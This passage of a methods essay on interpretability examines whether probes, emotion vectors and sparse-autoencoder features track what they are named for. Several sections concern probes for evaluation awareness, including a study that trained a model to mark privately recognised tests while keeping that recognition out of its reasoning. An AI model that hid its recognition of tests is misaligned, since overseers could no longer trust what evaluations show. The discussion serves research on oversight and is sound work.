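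The small effect of context is less certain. These percentages are the share of readings on one side of a cutoff, and nearly all of them are close to 0 or 100. Suppose benchmark format added 10 to the reading and an evaluation context added 2, with the cutoff at 5. The readings in the four cells would be 12, 10, 2 and 0, so the probe would classify all the prompts in benchmark format, and only those, as "evaluation". The context effect would be 0 percentage points even though context changed every reading. Average readings for the four cells would show whether something like this happened.

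### What the retrained probe may have learned

Devbunova trained another probe on 80 percent of the prompts from all four cells and tested it on the rest. Because both formats now appeared under both labels, format no longer gave the answer away. The effects almost swapped:

format: ½[(98.5 − 100.0) + (7.2 − 0.0)] ≈ 2.9 points

context: ½[(98.5 − 7.2) + (100.0 − 0.0)] ≈ 95.7 points

The interaction is −8.7 points. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept. The result shows that a linear probe can separate the two labels without relying on format alone. But the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, and each source has only one label. A probe could get the same score by learning to label prompts from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual "evaluation", and ShareGPT prompts and DeepSeek's rewrites of them "deployment". A random split could also put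 a chat request in the training set and its rewrite in the test set, both labeled "deployment".

Llama 3.1 8B's activations contain enough information to tell datasets apart. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on this model to detect malicious prompts from 18 datasets. A separate classifier, using SAE features, identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. The detection probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Devbunova's retrained probe needs the same kind of held-out test, with new sources in every cell.

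The casual evaluation cell is weak evidence about either probe. Its dialogues come from *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which took them from English listening exams for Chinese students. Each exam item had a dialogue, a question and possible answers, but Devbunova used only the first turn of the dialogue. One published dialogue opens with "Ma'am, you forgot your phone." Nothing in that line suggests a test, so the standard probe's 0.0 percent may not be a failure. The retrained probe's 100 percent is also suspicious, since there is so little evidence of a test for it to detect. It could instead have picked up simple grammar, short length or, if they remained in the text, MuTual's speaker labels, "M:" and "F:".

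A better casual evaluation cell would contain chat messages from people who really were testing a model, written so that a careful reader could tell. Devbunova's results also cover only linear probes on one model of modest size. They are strong evidence that the standard probe detects benchmark format, but they don't establish that the retrained probe detects evaluation.

### Earlier claims that the probes generalize

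Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported more encouraging results on Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred direction came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" For each question, they subtracted the activation at the answer letter meaning "no" from the activation at the letter meaning "yes". The pairs are closely matched, and the researchers balanced which letter meant "yes", so length, topic and format cannot explain the direction. But the pairs do not distinguish a direction for evaluation awareness from a direction for "yes" in general.

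On a dataset of test questions and real user requests, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The researchers concluded that the direction captured something meaningful about evaluation. But another of their directions, trained on true-or-false questions about ordinary facts unrelated to evaluation, reached 0.795. Noël also found that counts of individual words are enough to separate the test questions from the user requests almost perfectly.

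The direction also did well on other datasets, where the test prompts came from GSM8K and two other benchmarks, and the deployment prompts came from Alpaca and WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations. These test and deployment prompts differ in format in much the same way as Devbunova's. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their direction marked as tests were often more structured, and that its mistakes included user requests that resembled benchmark problems, such as one to find the least common values in a list. Such requests are naturally occurring deployment prompts in benchmark format, the combination on which Devbunova's standard probe failed.

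The two studies are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues show that their direction responds to something several benchmarks share beyond length or punctuation. Devbunova shows that good performance on such datasets can come almost entirely from format. We don't yet know whether format explains Nguyen and colleagues' results, because their direction came from different training data and a larger model. Running their direction on Devbunova's rewritten requests would check this directly. If it classified most of them as tests, its success on benchmarks would be poor evidence of evaluation awareness.

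### Matched tasks with different framings

Many studies keep the task the same and add text that says whether it is a test, instead of comparing datasets. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers built a direction from 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic, and thought it unlikely that the direction captured unrelated features. Matching the pairs is a reasonable precaution, but each of the many ways to tell a model that it is being tested brings in other content.

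Noël measured how much the choice of framing changes the direction. He wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, put the same tasks in each, and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs. For example, one evaluation framing described supervisors watching a trial, and one deployment framing described an agent halfway through a job. Only 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. The choice of evaluation framing accounted for 40 percent and the choice of deployment framing for 32 percent.

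Noël scored the directions on four Qwen2.5 models to test whether larger models had higher evaluation-awareness scores, and the framing could reverse the conclusion. Across the 36 combinations, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. With the evaluation framing fixed, changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. This is an interaction between model and framing, because the wording determines which models score higher. Correlations over four models are usually fragile, but the trend for a given framing was similar when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test items.

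Noël raises a different doubt about Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). Manek reported that, in two model families, the layer where evaluation awareness is easiest to read moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël found that resampling the test items typically moved the best layer across about a quarter of the network, so the method can't locate that layer precisely enough to show such a shift.

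A prompt's source and framing don't show whether the model recognized a test. A model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request, or a user's odd question as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label each prompt by whether the model recognized an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it did, while keeping that recognition out of its written reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU but only 5.0 percent of answers to HarmBench, though both are evaluations, and in 14.8 percent of answers to WildChat.

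The symbol depends on more than the format of the question. When the researchers kept the questions the same but added a statement that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose from 5.0 to 94.3 percent. But on AgentHarm, a test of harmful behavior by AI agents, the same statement raised the rate only from 0 to 6.3 percent, so the symbol is an imperfect label too.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten linear probes could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661. Directions from contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts, the kind Noël studied, scored between 0.45 and 0.56, which is about chance. The researchers had built all the probes on the original model, so changes during the extra training could explain some of the weak performance. Still, a direction from carefully matched prompts can distinguish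 between statements about testing but fail to detect when a model has recognized a test by itself.

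## Prompts that vary one quantity along a scale

The tests so far compare prompts that have a property with prompts that lack it. Many properties come in degrees, and a graded test varies the degree. The researcher writes a sentence with a slot for a number, fills the slot with a series of values, and checks whether the reading changes with what the numbers mean.

Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain." Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol. A normal single dose is 500 to 1,000 mg, adults should usually take no more than 4,000 mg in a day, and an overdose can destroy the liver. If an "afraid" direction represents fear, its reading should rise as X goes from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

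Only the number changes between prompts, so the cause of any change in the reading must depend on the number. The direction could still be tracking something uninteresting, such as how large the number is, how many digits it has, or how unusual it is to read about that much Tylenol.

Other templates can test these possibilities, because the researcher can predict for each one whether the reading should rise or fall. The second and third templates here are invented:

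| Template | A larger number is | If the direction tracks fear | If it tracks the size of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain. | bad news | rises | rises |
| The wildfire is {X} miles from my house. | good news | falls | rises |
| The warehouse ships {X} boxes of tylenol a day. | neither | stays flat | rises |

A series of numbers also has an order, which a single pair of prompts can't test. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the n numbers from lowest to highest, does the same for the n readings, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each prompt. Then

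ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose doses of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 mg gave readings of 0.010, 0.014, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041. The second and third readings are in the wrong order, so two ranks are off by 1 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. ρ is 1 if the reading rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

A high ρ is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the activation changes smoothly with the number, most directions will show a fairly steady rise or fall, whatever they represent. The 1-in-120 chance of five readings lining up perfectly assumes that they are in random order, and readings from one template aren't. Spearman's correlation also doesn't measure the shape of the curve, which may be more informative. Doses of 500 and 1,000 mg are both ordinary, so a direction that tracks danger should barely change between them and then climb as the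 dose passes 4,000 mg, while a direction that tracks the size of the number shouldn't bend there.

### Emotions that the prompt implies but doesn't name

Sofroniew and colleagues checked their emotion vectors in simpler ways before testing them on prompts that vary a number. They had made the vectors from stories that Claude wrote under instructions never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The word "afraid" therefore can't have contributed much to the "afraid" vector. But the published "afraid" stories are full of tight chests, racing hearts and shaking hands, so the vector could still respond to descriptions of a body under stress.

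The researchers next wrote 12 user messages that each imply one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. In the one for "sad", the user's dog of fourteen years died that morning. For each message, they computed the cosine similarity between the activation at the colon before the reply and each of the 12 emotion vectors. Each vector generally had its highest similarity with the message written for its emotion.

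These messages contain few bodily sensations, so the result counts against that explanation. But they differ from one another in almost every other way, and some contain emotional language. For example, the message for "loving" includes the word "grateful", and the one for "guilty" ends with the user feeling terrible. The "loving" vector also rose on all 12 messages, including the break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues think this reflects the model's tendency to give caring replies. If so, a reading at the colon can depend on the model's likely reply as well as on the message.

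### A dangerous dose

The number templates remove most of those differences. Sofroniew and colleagues found that as the dose of Tylenol grew to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. No word in the prompt is frightening by itself. The danger comes only from the number combined with the drug, so a detector of alarming words would not produce this result.

The fall in "calm" adds less evidence than it seems to, because vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to point in opposing directions, and an activation that moves toward "afraid" will usually move away from "calm". A larger dose is always worse in this template, so the template alone can't rule out that the vectors are responding to large numbers.

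A related experiment measured the effect across layers. In its two prompts, which differ by one digit, the user cheerfully reports having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. At that digit, early layers showed no clear difference in the "terrified" reading. In later layers the reading was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was largest at the colon before the reply. This pattern would be expected if early layers process the digit itself and later layers process what it means for this drug. The user sounds delighted in both prompts, so the reading doesn't simply follow the user's expressed feelings.

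Two other comparisons had similar results:

- **Negation:** Users wrote either that they were feeling an emotion or that they were not. At the emotion word, early layers gave similar readings for both. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to near zero.
- **Earlier context:** A user planned an anniversary party after writing that the marriage had been going either well or badly. The sentences about the party were identical, but in late layers the "happy" reading still differed between them.

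A researcher who tested only an early layer could conclude that these vectors track individual words, which is roughly true for that layer.

### The same test on an open model

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 171 emotions and 205,200 new stories. The test used 12 messages with implied emotions, and the intended vector had the highest reading of the 12 vectors for nine of them. In a smaller first run, with 50 stories per emotion instead of 1,200, the intended vector was highest for six.

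For the number test, Hong used six templates and four vectors ("afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm"), which makes 24 cases. The reading moved in the expected direction in 19 cases and had the wrong sign in the other five. The rank correlation was stronger than 0.7, in either direction, in 20 cases. Only four cases had a weaker correlation, so at least one of the five with the wrong sign was strong, and between 15 and 19 cases were both strong and correct.

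If the 24 cases were independent and each had an even chance of success, 19 or more would succeed about 0.3 percent of the time. But they come from only six templates, and the four vectors are related. If the four readings on a template always succeeded or failed together, the experiment would amount to six coin tosses, and the chance of at least five successes would be 11 percent. The strength of Hong's result lies between these extremes. Adding templates would strengthen it much more than adding vectors or values of X.

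The total also doesn't separate templates where a larger number is good news from those where it is bad news, which is the most useful comparison. Hong describes two of the templates, the Tylenol dose and the number of hours without food or drink. In both, a larger number is bad news and the "afraid" reading rises. Vectors that tracked only the size of the number, with "afraid" and "sad" rising and "happy" and "calm" falling every time, would get 12 of 24 cases right if a larger number were good news in half of the templates, but 20 if it were good news in only one. Hong doesn't say which five cases had the wrong sign. If they were concentrated in the good-news templates, the result would be much less impressive.

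A smaller problem is that Hong labels the readings as cosines, but they run from about −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. They are probably some kind of dot product, which would fit Hong's explanation that Llama has larger activations. The length of the activation may change with X, so dot products and cosines could rank the same prompts differently.

### How much of "afraid" is just "bad"?

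The "afraid" curve could also rise because the vector measures how bad the news is. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which their 171 vectors differ most. The first accounts for 26 percent of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second accounts for 15 percent and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. "Afraid" and "sad" are both unpleasant, so their vectors probably have much in common.

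The finding about valence holds up well in open models:

- Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B, using a version without any training as an assistant.
- Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the values at the best layer, which makes them somewhat flattering.
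- Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. A classifier that used only the eight readings could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89 and 91 percent accuracy.

So emotion vectors carry a lot of plain sentiment. Some of it may come from individual words. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, where context has had no effect yet. But emotion vectors respond to more than their own names. When a document contained the emotion word, the vector's highest reading fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. At least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express any concept, though the activation at such a token can reflect the text before it, as it does at the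 colon.

Arousal replicates less well, which is a problem for a test that depends on intensity. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, and doesn't count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the correlation depended on which model had written the stories. In the two models they tested, it reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories by Gemma, but only 0.17 and 0.21 with stories by Apertus. If a new model fails a dose test, the cause may be the stories used to make the vector.

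The choice of layer could also cause a failure. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories by Apertus, the valence correlation peaked in the first half of the network and was near zero by layer 18 of 42. A researcher who copied the choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the network would read well past the peak.

Comparing several unpleasant emotions on the same template is one way to separate fear from general badness. If the "sad" vector rises with the dose of Tylenol as much as the "afraid" vector does, badness is enough to explain both. Increasing X in "My dog died last week after {X} years with us" should raise "sad" and leave "afraid" roughly flat. If both vectors rise on both templates, their names are more specific than the evidence supports.

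### What else rises with the dose

If the "afraid" reading rises with the dose, falls as the wildfire gets farther away, and behaves differently from "sad", then it depends on what the number means, but fear is still only one candidate for what it tracks. A larger dose also increases the danger to the user, the severity of the situation and the need for a warning in the reply. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests more broadly that emotion vectors pick up the kind of situation a model is in. The prompt about a cheerful user with 8,000 mg of Tylenol shows that the user doesn't have to express fear, but all the other candidates are present in that prompt.

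The need for a warning is a serious candidate because the researchers took their readings at the colon just before the model's reply. A high "afraid" reading there may have more to do with the alarmed reply to come than with the user's state. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one that would suit the reply. In one, the user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. The emotion readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon. The researchers also averaged the readings over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings at the colon and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message.

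To separate danger from the need for a warning, a researcher needs templates in which only one of them rises. Here are two invented ones:

| Template | Danger | Need for a warning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| My surgeon says tomorrow's operation has a {X} percent risk of death, and I've decided to go ahead. What should I pack? | rises | roughly flat | rises |
| I'm about to leave a {X}-dollar tip on a 40-dollar lunch. How do I say "thank you" in Italian? | flat | rises | rises |

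The patient already knows the risk and has accepted it, so a higher risk means more danger but little new reason for a warning. Nobody is in danger at the restaurant, but a tip of 4,000 dollars is probably a typing error that the user would want to hear about. An "afraid" reading that rises only with the risk of the operation fits a response to danger, and one that rises only with the tip fits a response to the need for a warning. If it rises with both, severity is the simplest explanation. The comparison depends only on whether each curve rises, because steepness can't be compared between percentages and dollars.

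## How often a direction responds when it should and when it should not

Graded prompts show whether a reading moves the right way. Anyone who wants to use a direction as a detector also needs to know how often it will be wrong about a new text. That requires a cutoff, so that a reading above it counts as a response. For SAE features the cutoff is usually zero, since most of their readings are exactly zero. For a probe or a difference of means, the researcher has to choose one. Every text then belongs to one of four groups:

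| | Direction responds | Direction stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Text has the target concept** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Text lacks the target concept** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of texts with the concept in which the direction responds. Specificity is the share of texts without the concept in which it does not respond, and 1 minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of responses that occur in texts with the concept. Lowering the cutoff for a response raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so neither number means much alone. For example, a direction that responds to every text has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

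### A concept in one text per thousand

Suppose 1 text in 1,000 contains the concept, and a direction has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In 100,000 texts, it responds to 90 of the 100 that contain the concept and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. Its precision, the share of its responses that are correct, is 90 / 1,089, or about 8 percent.

If p is the share of texts with the concept, then

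precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

On a test set where half the texts have the concept, the same direction has a precision of 99 percent. A researcher can use this balanced set to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but has to recalculate precision for the intended use.

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall to 0.09 percent for precision to reach even 50 percent. Small tests can't measure a rate that low. Even a direction with a false-positive rate of 1 percent has a 13 percent chance of producing no false positives on 200 prompts. The choice of prompts also matters, because a direction can have high specificity on ordinary requests but very low specificity on harmless requests with alarming words, as the harmfulness probes described earlier did.

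### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers often name a direction based on the passages with the highest readings. None of these passages can be a false negative, because the direction responded to all of them. They give some evidence of precision, but only for the strongest responses.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading such passages can be. Neuron 221, one entry of the final activation of the early language model BERT, seemed to have a clear meaning, but that meaning varied with the source of the text. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most asked what a song meant, the top Wikipedia sentences began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Across four collections of text, the neurons in the study had 2.5 distinct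 patterns on average.

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82 percent of random directions and 80 percent of neurons, but in only 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences. A likely reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another.

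A made-up case from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, shows what the top examples can't settle. There are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to the dogs and the cat. The scores depend on which concept someone thinks the neuron represents:

| Description | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 |
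| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 |

Someone who sees only the three pictures that activate the neuron cannot choose between the descriptions "pet" and "animal". A description that is too broad lowers sensitivity, and one that is too narrow lowers precision. Finding both kinds of error requires both pictures that fit the description and pictures that activate the neuron.

### Scoring a description by what it predicts

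Some methods for scoring a feature's description use existing text. In simulation, a model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token of some held-out passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, the model only has to say which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the description. In other methods, a language model writes new text that fits the description, and the researcher checks whether the feature responds.

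A description can have a high simulation score and still do badly in prompt tests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6 percent of neurons reached. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. Sensitivity, the share of these words and phrases that the neurons responded to, was 64 percent. The researchers also collected text that activated each neuron. Precision, the share of this text that fit the description, was only 50 percent. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall.) One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

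The high simulation scores came from ten passages per neuron, five with the highest readings and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 percent of passages mention 2001, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the five random passages does, and the wrong description can then get a perfect score.

More random passages don't help if the scoring formula barely registers errors about rare concepts. Suppose a feature responds to 1 text in 1,000, and its description fits those texts and equally many others. Sensitivity is only 0.5. But balanced accuracy, a common score, averages the share of activating texts that fit the description and the share of silent texts that don't:

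½ × (1 + 0.999) = 0.9995

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring formulas by randomly doubling the number of inputs that counted as fitting a description and, in a separate test, by removing half of them. Only five reliably gave a lower score in both tests. These include the correlation over randomly sampled inputs and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. The correlation fell in only 60 percent of the doubling tests when half the sample came from the highest readings, as in the GPT-2 XL scores.

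Generated text has the opposite weakness, because it can miss that a description is too narrow. Every new picture of a dog would activate the pet neuron, so the description "dog" would score perfectly even though the neuron also responds to other pets. The instructions can also make the test too easy. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) requires sentences that "unambiguously match" the description, which leaves out the borderline cases where false negatives are probably most common.

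Another problem with scores on existing text is that a rule can score well just by counting marked tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports this in fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. By Chen's reconstruction, passages that activate a GPT-2 feature have 1.9 marked tokens on average, and passages that don't have 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks and is given the number in the non-activating passages. On 500 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, against 0.838 for language models that read both the text and the description. A version of the rule that wasn't given that number scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

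The language models don't seem to have exploited the count. When Chen used ordinary passages without these cues, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real readings. The correlation was only 0.013 when the scorer read a description of some other feature, so the descriptions do contain information. But a score of 0.84 is less impressive when compared with the result of counting. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores, which makes it risky to compare numbers from different papers.

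### Is the description wrong, or the feature?

A low score on generated text may mean either that the description is wrong or that the feature responds unreliably to the concept, even though the description names it correctly.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt. Its automatic description was "belt", but text about ordinary belts doesn't activate it. The description still scored well on existing text, presumably because the passages that strongly activate the feature contain the word.

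Puri and colleagues also measured how much improving the descriptions helps. Their clarity score is 1 if the feature always has higher readings on text generated from the description than on ordinary text, and 0 if the readings don't distinguish the two. For an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Neuronpedia's descriptions had an average clarity of 0.43. New descriptions, written with better prompts and cleaner data, reached 0.57. Since the features hadn't changed, the old descriptions must have caused part of the low scores. Clarity was lower, at 0.46, for an SAE with about 65,000 features. Puri and colleagues suspect that narrower features are harder to describe, but the larger SAE's features could also be less reliable.

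Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, distinguish between these explanations by leaving the description out. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it: the ten with the highest readings and five from the rest, favoring higher readings. They gave GPT-4.1-mini these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and instructed it to write ten new ones that kept whatever the examples had in common and varied only what varied among them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

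For the "belt" feature, a model that sees the examples would probably write about people with years of practice under their belts, and the feature would respond. If text written from the description doesn't activate a feature but text written from the examples does, the problem is the description. If neither does, the problem is more likely the feature. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the prompt in early experiments, fewer of the new passages activated the features. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

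The main test used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable (a score of at least 0.9), 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7 percent) had 0.2 or less.

Ten passages give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. If the passages were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.75 would respond to five or fewer about 8 percent of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. It would respond to two or fewer only about once in 2,400 tries, so chance can't explain many of the 23.

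The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a highly interpretable feature with real examples for that feature, without knowing which passages were which. They judged 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of 24 real activating passages. That second sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in quality, but the check does rule out that most of the failures were off topic. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of exactly zero. For three of them, the new passages may have failed because the words that should have activated the feature had no text before them.

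The method also can't always distinguish an unreliable feature from one that responds consistently to a narrower pattern. The language model and the annotators both have to guess the concept from 15 examples, and if neither notices the narrower pattern, the feature will look unreliable. Its sensitivity to the concept people see in the examples is still low, which is what matters to someone who plans to rely on the name.

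Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, meaning those with more features. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. These averages exclude rare features, because Tian and colleagues required each feature to have at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens of text. They also discarded features that often failed to activate on their own examples once the passages had been shortened to about 20 tokens. This second filter removed 51 percent of the features in the narrower SAEs and 79 percent in the widest. It keeps failures caused by shortening from being counted as low sensitivity, but it biases the sample toward features that need little context. Sensitivity still declined with width when the researchers changed the filter's threshold and when they adjusted for how often features are active.

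### Absorption

SAE training can itself create false negatives. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens when one concept always implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose "starts with S" adds u to the activation and the meaning "short" adds w, where u and w are perpendicular vectors of length 1. At the word "short", the activation is u + w.

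An SAE could rebuild the activation u + w for the word "short" with two features, one for each direction. Each would have a reading of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Alternatively, the "short" feature could have the direction (u + w)/√2. It would then rebuild the whole activation alone with a reading of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, as long as the "starts with S" feature has a reading of 0. Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favors the second, which has the lower penalty. The "short" feature then absorbs part of the "starts with S" feature, so the "starts with S" feature responds to words that start with S except "short".

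Chanin and colleagues found this solution in simulated activations and then in real SAEs. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature responds to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". A separate feature responds to "short" instead, and its direction includes a "starts with S" component. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers kept the "starts with S" component and ablated the rest, the effect disappeared.

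Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low sensitivity, while the less sparse ones tended to have the reverse. None of these features identified first letters as well as a linear probe did.

The same process could affect safety monitoring. A "harmful request" feature might not respond to requests about bombs because the SAE has a "bomb" feature that covers them. The top examples would look fine, but the feature would miss a common kind of harmful request. A researcher who finds false negatives should check which other features respond to those texts. Sometimes several features together cover a concept. In one SAE, one feature responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Each had poor sensitivity to "starts with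 L", but their combined sensitivity was good.

Absorption probably explains moderate sensitivity better than it explains the 23 features with sensitivity of 0.2 or below, because a general feature with a few gaps would still respond to most new examples.

### Attempts to repair sensitivity

In 2026, several groups tried to train SAEs with fewer gaps. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, which reduced absorption in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that encourages the SAE to choose features consistently across texts. This reduced both absorption and feature splitting without worsening reconstruction.

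Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied a different cause. They worked with TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the k highest. They measured sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase, and tested every combination of three widths and three values of k in SAEs for GPT-2. For rare features, which are active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Many rare features barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest above it.

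Their repair adds a penalty during training when a feature that is active on a text doesn't stay clearly above its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction, but these features were still inactive on nearly half of the paraphrases. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen2.5 model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. A paraphrase can also remove the exact wording that a feature responds to, in which case the feature should be inactive.

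These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that at a given width, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity. The two groups used different kinds of SAE and different tests. Tian and colleagues excluded the rarest features and looked for a response at any token of a new example, while Huang, Jiang and colleagues focused on rare features and averaged the activations over each text. Running both tests on the same SAEs would help show which difference matters.

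The effect of width is also in dispute. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. Some general features disappeared as the SAEs grew, as absorption and splitting would predict, but returned at still larger sizes. In all three hierarchies they tested, the SAEs recovered general and specific concepts best at one of the two largest sizes. They argue that larger SAEs should keep both kinds of feature if researchers set the sparsity appropriately. Tian and colleagues tested SAEs with up to a million features on Gemma 2 2B and found that average sensitivity did not recover in this way, though an average over many features could hide the return of a few general ones.

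## Searching for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features

A counterexample search looks for a text that contradicts the hypothesis that a direction tracks the concept it is named after. Sensitivity and specificity instead describe how the direction performs on a sample of texts. The searcher studies when the direction responds, then writes prompts meant to make it respond when the concept is absent or fail to respond when the concept is present.

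Suppose a "reasoning" feature responds to 95 percent of worked math solutions and 2 percent of news articles. A feature for the phrase "First, I need to" could respond at the same rates if nearly all the solutions contain that phrase and few of the articles do. The prompt "First, I need to find my other shoe" should activate only the phrase feature. Searching for counterexamples can also uncover confounds that nobody anticipated, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. But the results don't measure how often a feature is wrong on ordinary text. A feature that fails on six of ten prompts written to break it may still classify 98 percent of ordinary texts correctly.

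### The candidates

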